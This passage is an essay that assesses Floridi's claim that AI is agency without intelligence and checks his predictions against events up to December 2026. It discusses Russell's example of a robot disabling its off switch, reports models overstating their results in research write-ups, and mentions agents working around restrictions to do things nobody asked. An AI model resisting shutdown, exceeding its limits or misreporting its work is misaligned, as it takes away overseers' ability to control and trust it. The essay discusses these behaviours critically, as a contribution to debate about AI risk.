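In an interview with Brazilian researchers, published in 2024, Floridi gave three conditions for this kind of agency. The agent interacts with the world and changes it, it learns from the results, and it can change its own rules to do better. He and J. W. Sanders had proposed a more formal version in 2004, with the labels interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, and Floridi kept those labels in his book *La differenza fondamentale* (2025). An agent in the 2004 version has an internal state s and a rule f that produces its next state from the present one and an input x:

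s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t))

Interactivity means that the agent and its surroundings affect each other. Autonomy means that the agent's state can change without an outside prompt. Adaptability means that experience can change the rule that governs those changes of state. A simple thermostat reacts to room temperature but never changes its own rule, so it isn't adaptable. None of the three conditions requires understanding, consciousness or intentions.

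| | Changes the world | Learns from the result | Changes its own rules | Understands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | yes | no | no | no |
| Chess program with fixed rules | yes | no | no | no |
| Chess program that trains itself | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Dog | yes | yes | yes | a little |
| Person | yes | yes | yes | fully |

Floridi says a river carves its valley but cannot learn from doing so. In the Public Seminar interview, he allowed that dogs have some level of meaning, but said that only people, as far as anyone knows, use it to make sense of the world. He treats chess programs as a single case, but they don't all meet his three conditions for agency. AlphaZero, which improved by playing against itself, meets all three, while a program that follows rules its engineers wrote by hand does not. He calls the area between the river and the person a "middle ground" that people had never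 seen before, because success had always required some biological intelligence, even if only that of a cat catching a mouse.

The table ranks agents by the understanding behind their actions, not by how much those actions can achieve. A chess program therefore ranks below a dog, even though it plays chess better than any person.

A second *AI as Agency without Intelligence* paper (2025) defends what Floridi calls the multiple realisability of agency, the idea that very different things can have agency, just as a pendulum and a quartz crystal can both keep time. On this view, agency does not require a mind. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, reports that Floridi distinguishes artificial agency from artificial social agency. Campedelli wants criminologists to study interacting AI systems because they can produce harm that nobody programmed.

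The preface to the book's Spanish edition, *Esto no es inteligencia* (2026), compares "AI" to "horsepower", a term nobody takes literally. Floridi insists that changing the label does not make the technology less important.

The definition fits a language model less neatly than AlphaZero. Training changes the model's parameters, but they usually stay fixed in ordinary use, so the model isn't rewriting its own rules when it answers a question. Floridi could reply that the agent is the whole system, including the company that keeps retraining the model, though that system would then include intelligent people. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that language models are not autonomous agents, partly because they do not generate their own goals.

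### Whether generative AI changed his mind

The Brazilian researchers asked Floridi whether generative AI had changed his view of the Singularitarians. He said the problem "has become worse", because ChatGPT's successes had persuaded people that the singularity was near. He said a chess program can beat anyone, but if the fire alarm goes off, the human player leaves the building while the program keeps playing until it burns. He added that nothing like superintelligence was coming "at any time in the future".

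He also had a new answer to the argument that engineers can produce brains because nature did. He replied that nature also produced the solar system, which nobody expects engineers to build. The comparison isn't very good, because a solar system is out of reach mainly due to its size, and a brain weighs only about 1.5 kilograms.

In the same interview, Floridi went further than in any of his earlier essays, joking that "artificial intelligence" is a contradiction in terms, like "a happily married bachelor". A married bachelor is logically impossible, yet from 2015 to 2022 he had insisted that true AI was logically possible, though implausible. Taken literally, the joke changes his claim from one about evidence to one about definitions. It would be unfair to read much into a spoken joke, however, especially as he also said he would be happy for someone to prove him wrong in ten years' time.

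In September 2026, ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian scholars in North America, published another interview, *Luciano Floridi*. In it, Floridi said that AI systems translate, diagnose, check legal documents, "do advanced maths" and write sonnets "without understanding anything whatsoever". He said his phone easily beats him at chess but understands as much as his grandmother's coffee pot.

He also said that he had not changed his mind since a February 2020 column for *la Repubblica*'s weekly magazine, in which he argued that AI's enthusiasts and its doomsayers are secretly allies, because both assume that AI is an intelligence on course to surpass ours. But his view of what machines can do had changed considerably. In 2020 he and Chiriatti cited an equation that GPT-3 got wrong as one of its shortcomings, and by 2026 he was listing advanced mathematics among the things machines do.

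### Danger without understanding

*Artificial Agency* (2026), a review of the 2025 book in the Italian gynaecologists' magazine Gyneco AOGOI, says the book's lesson is that the real risk is people's muddled concepts, not the excessive power of machines. That would follow if a machine had to understand something to be dangerous, but Bostrom and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, think it doesn't have to.

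Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Neither definition mentions understanding or consciousness. PhilTech Talks' *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency* points out that Russell and Floridi both define AI in terms of agency, so their views are closer than their conclusions suggest.

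Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. Suppose it has a 90% chance of succeeding if it leaves its off switch alone, because someone might turn it off, and a 99% chance if it disables the switch first. A program that picks the plan more likely to succeed will disable the switch, even though it doesn't fear death or know what coffee is. The danger comes from a badly chosen goal together with the ability to plan, and it grows with that ability.

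Floridi describes a chess program that keeps playing while everything around it burns, to show how limited the machine is. But a system that carries on with its one task regardless of its surroundings is very close to what Bostrom fears. The chess program is harmless because it can only move pieces.

The risk therefore depends on whether a machine can plan over long periods and act widely in the world. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung treats agency as a profile with several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and direct impact on the surroundings, and connects it to the risk that AI systems will seek power. Floridi's three conditions for agency don't include planning, so a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a flat could meet all three without threatening anyone.

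Floridi's thesis doesn't include a prediction about how well machines will perform. He might add one, arguing that planning in a changing world needs real understanding, so machines without it will always fail outside the surroundings people have prepared for them. In the Brazilian interview he said that his self-driving car would get nowhere on an unmarked country track. If that limit is permanent, it offers real protection.

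His best reply, which he gave to ISSNAF, is that a system that understands nothing cannot be responsible for what it does, so the people who designed, bought and deployed it must be, "however hard it becomes to say which of them". On this view, when a robot disables its off switch, somebody gave it a bad goal or deployed it without proper checks. The review in Gyneco AOGOI applies this to hospitals, where a doctor cannot hand responsibility for a diagnosis to software.

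This is a good rule. Companies that expect to pay for damage have a reason to test their products. The rule also stops them from blaming the machine, an excuse that talk of rogue AI might make easier.

But it settles only who is to blame, not how likely the harm is. A bridge collapse does the same damage whether or not the engineers are at fault. Liability also deters poorly when the damage could exceed what a company can pay. A firm worth $1 trillion might run a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the firm can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $10 billion, a hundredth as much. Liability could not be enforced at all after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

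Floridi takes smaller versions of the problem seriously. In *Esto no es inteligencia* he writes that AI in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza has cut the time for human decisions to seconds. He adds that settling responsibility is especially important, and especially hard, when the results are unpredictable. He suggests spreading responsibility among everyone involved in building and running a system, and perhaps making people liable even where they were not careless. He also conjectures that generative AI is inherently fallible, which gives people a reason to be careful about putting it in charge of anything important. So he accepts that machines which understand nothing can do serious harm that nobody intended. He disagrees with Bostrom and Russell about how large that harm could become, and the machines' lack of understanding doesn't settle the question.

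### Whether any task could count against the thesis

In 2015 Floridi teased AItheists for making what computers cannot do a "conveniently movable target". As soon as a machine did the supposedly impossible thing, they named another. It is fair to ask whether he has done the same, given what happened with mathematics between 2020 and 2026.

Floridi has a decent defence against the charge that he distinguished doing a task better from thinking better only to explain ChatGPT away, because he has drawn that distinction since 2015. He and Chiriatti also wrote in 2020 that "what computers cannot do" had never been a convincing title for a publication, and that how far machines might get without intelligence was an entirely open question. A good sonnet written by a computer would refute an AItheist who says that no computer will ever write one, but Floridi never made that prediction.

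Floridi treats a machine's failures as showing that it lacks intelligence and its successes as achieved without intelligence, so no performance can count against his view. In *Can artificial agents act?*, Striano suggests that whether machines are intelligent probably depends on how one defines intelligence. They have some if it means solving problems, but may have none if it also means understanding what the problem is about. Floridi told the Brazilian researchers that there are as many forms of intelligence as of stupidity, but this doesn't provide a way to test for intelligence.

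Floridi says that it matters how a result comes about, so evidence about what happens inside the machine could still count against him. His jigsaw story includes the factual claim that the machine handles only the blank side of the pieces. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They found that its internal activity encoded which squares held which pieces, and when they altered that activity, the model's choice of moves changed to match. This falls well short of human understanding, and Floridi could call it more syntax, but tracking the board is more than matching the shapes of words. If he would discount any such finding in advance, his thesis is a definition rather than a factual claim about machines.

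If Floridi treated the claim that AI has agency without intelligence as a definition, he would also lose the reassurance it offers. Floridi and Chiriatti wrote that the only limit on what machines can do without intelligence is "human ingenuity", and the preface to the 2025 book repeats this. On that view, machines might one day do research, run companies or design better machines without understanding anything, and Good's intelligence explosion requires only that they design better machines.

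## How Floridi's predictions compare with events

Floridi seldom gives dates or numbers in his predictions about AI, so many of them are hard to check. The claims below are specific enough to compare with events up to early December 2026.

| Date | What Floridi claimed | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | No program will win the Loebner Prize gold medal before 16 July 2018 | The contest | Right |
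| 2020 | Another AI winter is on its way | Investment in AI | Wrong so far |
| 2022 | AI's failures at the Turing test show its state for the foreseeable future | A controlled test in 2025 | Wrong |
| 2022 | Machines will do more and more tasks, some of them beyond people | Mathematics in 2026 | Right |
| 2022 | Nothing in present computer science leads towards intelligent machines | Paid work and research tasks | Open, but harder to defend |
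| 2024 | AI is a tech bubble that will burst | Share prices | Partly right |
| 2015 onwards | Superintelligence is not coming | Whether one has appeared | Right so far |

### The aubergine bet and the Turing test

On 16 July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said at the Aspen Institute that many people in AI thought a computer was close to passing the Turing test, "within the next five years". Floridi replied in 2015 that the last people one should ask whether something is possible are those with "abundant financial reasons to reassure you that it is". He promised to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the Loebner Prize gold medal before Schmidt's five years were up. He invited Schmidt, Gates, Hawking and Musk to accept the bet and name a food they disliked. He was following the example of Robert Metcalfe, who in 1997 put a copy of his failed prediction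 about the internet through a food processor and drank it.

Floridi won the bet. The best program each year took a bronze medal, and none had won silver or gold when the contest stopped after 2019. He deserves credit for backing his own judgement against a confident forecast from inside the industry. But the bet was safer than it sounds, because the gold medal required a program to handle sound and images as well as typed conversation. A program that fooled the judges in text alone would have earned only silver.

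Floridi then drew too broad a conclusion from the result. In 2022, when no program had yet passed the Turing test, he cited the test and the Loebner Prize as examples of "the state of AI today and for any realistically foreseeable future". A program passed about three years later.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported the change in their 2025 paper *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, and then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen ran the experiment with 126 undergraduates and again with 158 people recruited online. Interrogators who could only guess would mistake the program for the person half the time.

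| Program | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular kind of person | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with the same instructions | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the role | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the role | 21% |

With the role, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. Llama's 56% was too close to half to distinguish from guessing.

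Floridi could fairly object that many of the interrogators in San Diego wasted their questions on small talk. He also doesn't have to call GPT-4.5 intelligent because it passed, since he never thought that passing was enough. But after 2025 he could no longer cite machines' failure at the test as evidence.

### The winter that did not come

An AI winter is a period when funding and interest fall because AI has disappointed inflated hopes. AI winters occurred in the late 1970s and around 1990. In *AI and Its New Winter*, a short editorial from early 2020, Floridi discussed another, which he thought predictable. He described a winter as a time when business and the media lose enthusiasm, investors choose more carefully and journalists move on to the next trend.

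In the editorial, Floridi treats the winter as something to expect and focuses largely on what people should learn from it, such as asking whether AI will replace an existing way of doing things or merely add to it. But the editorial isn't a proper forecast, because he gives no date and doesn't say how far investment would have to fall to count as a winter.

GPT-3 appeared a few months later and ChatGPT in November 2022. The nearest thing to a winter was in 2022, when private investment in AI fell by 26.7%, the first yearly fall in a decade, according to Stanford University's AI Index. That might count as a cold spell by Floridi's description, but journalists kept covering AI, and private investment grew by 44.5% in 2024, according to the Index.

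An AI winter may still come. Floridi himself says that seasons return, which makes his prediction almost impossible to refute. He gave no date for the winter, although he had mocked Singularitarians for choosing dates that nobody could hold them to.

### The bubble

*Why the AI Hype is Another Tech Bubble*, from autumn 2024, makes a bolder prediction. Floridi compares the enthusiasm for AI with the dot-com bubble, the telecoms bubble, the Chinese technology bubble, the cryptocurrency boom and the bubble in technology shares. In all of them he finds a technology that might really change things, speculation that runs ahead of results, new ways of justifying high prices, a rush of small investors and regulation that is too weak. He offers advice on limiting the damage from the "impending bubble burst".

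All five cases in Floridi's comparison ended badly, so they can't show how often a boom with these features ends well. To estimate that, he would also need to examine booms that had the same features but did not collapse.

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, stood at roughly 18,000 when the paper came out. It then rose by about half, to a record in October 2026. On 5 November it fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below that record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Chip companies' shares fell further, and 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that their main index had lost a quarter of its value in two months. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*.

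Despite these large falls, the index was still about a third higher than when Floridi warned of a burst. It would have to lose another quarter of its value to return to that level. The Nasdaq lost 78% in the dot-com crash.

People who spot bubbles are often early, which doesn't prove them wrong. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, when the Nasdaq was at about 1,300. The index nearly quadrupled before it collapsed, but by October 2002 it had fallen to about 1,100. Later events may yet vindicate Floridi too. As of December 2026, it is fair to say that he was right about the danger, but the burst he expected has not happened on the scale of his own examples.

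A bursting bubble would also be weak evidence about superintelligence. A share price depends on the profits that investors expect, and a technology can improve quickly while its makers earn little, because they have borrowed too much or because competition forces them to sell cheaply. Amazon's shares lost over 90% of their value after the dot-com bubble, while online shopping kept growing. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on spending and American politics, none of which is a limit on what the machines can do. Floridi's paper acknowledges that AI could transform a great deal, so its argument doesn't depend on confusing share prices with technical progress, but a reader would be wrong to take a crash as proof that AI has stalled.

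### Who gains from the fear

Floridi first suspected financial motives among optimists about AI. In 2015 he criticized Schmidt, whose company was buying AI firms and had an interest in saying that thinking machines were near. By 2026 he suspected pessimists as well. He told the Spanish journalist Patricia Fernández de Lis that the theory of an AI apocalypse is "the sum of misinformation, propaganda, interests and greed". That wording comes from the headline of the Portuguese version, *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda*, published under the name of Garcia (2026). *Are we all going to die or is it just theatrics?* (Pascual, 2026) reported that other experts also see no scientific evidence for extinction and think the warnings can serve "very specific interests".

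The idea is plausible, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful also implies that it is powerful. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It stated in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. That statement might well appeal to potential investors.

But the same month, METR, the non-profit that measures AI time horizons, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said the company had understated how much its progress was speeding up. A firm that simply profited from alarm would have had no reason to understate this. The charge also fits some people much less well than others. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers.

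Some on Floridi's side of the argument have interests at stake too. In 2022 Floridi quoted a 2016 announcement by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, which gave its "Luddite Award" to Musk, Hawking and others for spreading fear of AI. Technology companies help fund the foundation. Motives are a good reason to check a claim carefully, but this funding doesn't make the foundation's view of Musk wrong, just as Anthropic's share sale doesn't make a warning false.

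### Machines that do more and more

Floridi made one of his better predictions in 2022, while arguing against something else. He wrote that people would see machines "able to perform more and more tasks", some of which "will be beyond our abilities". On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical questions with a million-dollar prize. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. There is a dispute over credit, which does not affect the proof's validity. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

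Floridi can therefore say that he expected machines to do such things, but he did not expect that doing them would bring machines closer to intelligence. In the same 2022 essay, he writes that smart technologies have "the intelligence of an abacus, i.e., zero", and that however many zeros you add up, you stay where you started. In the Spanish-language magazine *Letras Libres*, Floridi (2023) wrote that large language models are not a step towards any science-fiction AI.

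If "intelligence" here means the ability to do a wide range of intellectual work, the scores are no longer zero. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as design, video and data analysis, at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models scored about 21%.

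That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, on work that nobody designed for machines. It is hard to reconcile with Floridi's comparison of AI to a climber who has reached the top of the tree. But the best agent still fell short on well over half of the projects, and another result from the same month fits his view better.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. No model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level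 at analysing a data centre.

Floridi's idea of enveloping helps explain why the same generation of machines can do so well at some tasks and so poorly at others. A proof checker is close to a perfect envelope because it accepts or rejects each step, so thousands of agents can try things and keep what works without anyone judging their efforts. There is no comparable check for which result in a research report is the interesting one. The freelance projects fall in between, since the client's brief and files limit the job but leave plenty to taste.

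Floridi's explanation holds up well, but as a forecast it depends on the envelope staying small, and the Remote Labor Index suggests that machines are getting better at working without one. Companies may also be extending the envelope to more kinds of work. That would fit his theory, but machines would still end up doing most of what people do.

### Faster progress, but no explosion

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, an estimate based on internal data from Anthropic. METR found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could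 help competitors.

A doubling of speed is the kind of thing Good described, but it isn't an explosion. For that, each improvement has to make the next one arrive sooner. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes T months and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If r is less than 1, the time needed for any number of doublings stays below

T + Tr + Tr² + … = T / (1 − r)

If the first doubling of ability takes 12 months (T) and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before (r = 1/2), ability would grow without limit within two years, until a physical constraint stopped it. If r is 1, every doubling takes a year and progress is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows. METR compared only two periods, which is too few to tell whether the next speed-up will be larger or smaller.

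Epoch AI's October 2026 test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, suggests that people were still supplying the important ideas. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. AI was therefore speeding up research that people directed, which is less than Good imagined but much more than Floridi's comparison with an abacus implies.

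Floridi also mocked people who feared losing control of their next car "because it will have a mind of its own". In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their agents had done things nobody asked for, often by working around a restriction. Most of the reported damage was small, and the agents need not have had minds to do any of this.

Such incidents fit Floridi's thesis of agency without intelligence very well, but they fit his jokes less well. In 2022 he wrote that the trouble "is always human stupidity or evil nature". That is true only if it counts as stupidity when competent engineers set a restriction and an agent finds a way past it. Read that way, the sentence covers every possible accident.

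Superintelligence has not appeared. This favours Floridi only slightly, because few of the people he was arguing with expected it by now. If a worried reader in 2015 gave it a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and Floridi gave it none, then the reader also thought its absence was 95% likely. Its absence should therefore raise the odds of Floridi's view against the reader's by about a twentieth. Continued absence would be strong evidence only around the middle of the century, when Bostrom thought there was a sizeable chance of human-level machines.

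### What Floridi said in autumn 2026

Floridi's view did not visibly change that autumn. On 5 September, three days before OpenAI's proof, the Argentine newspaper *Perfil* published Fontevecchia's interview with him, *No debemos intentar frenar la IA* (2026). He said that people should not try to slow AI down and should adopt it intelligently and critically. Three weeks after the proof, he appeared in an item from the Italian news agency Italpress, *La trappola dell'Apocalisse e i veri rischi dell'IA* ("The Trap of the Apocalypse and the Real Risks of AI", 2026).

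In the interview with Fernández de Lis, Floridi defended the "surprising" change that AI represents but still insisted that nobody should call it intelligence. He has never had much difficulty holding both views. The proof was further evidence of the change but, on his understanding of intelligence, had no bearing on whether AI is intelligent.

He spoke to Italpress again in New York on 10 November, five days after the worst of the share falls. The headline of Italpress' *Intelligenza artificiale, Floridi a New York* (2026) quotes him as saying that the big technology companies "have sold too many promises", which sums up the argument of his bubble paper. In Italpress' *Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati e l'impatto ambientale* (2026), published the same day, he said "there is a good fear", which people ought to have of AI because it is "an extremely powerful tool".

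Floridi's fears in New York were probably not a retreat from his position in 2015, when he called worry about superintelligence laughable. He had always said that digital technology has enormous effects and that people may misuse it. The fears he named in New York were about who controls what, about data and about the environment. They concern the people who own and use the technology, so they are consistent with seeing it as a tool.

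The agent incidents are a difficulty for Floridi here, because asking who controls a system assumes that somebody does. In those incidents, the agents did not stay within the limits set by the companies that owned them.
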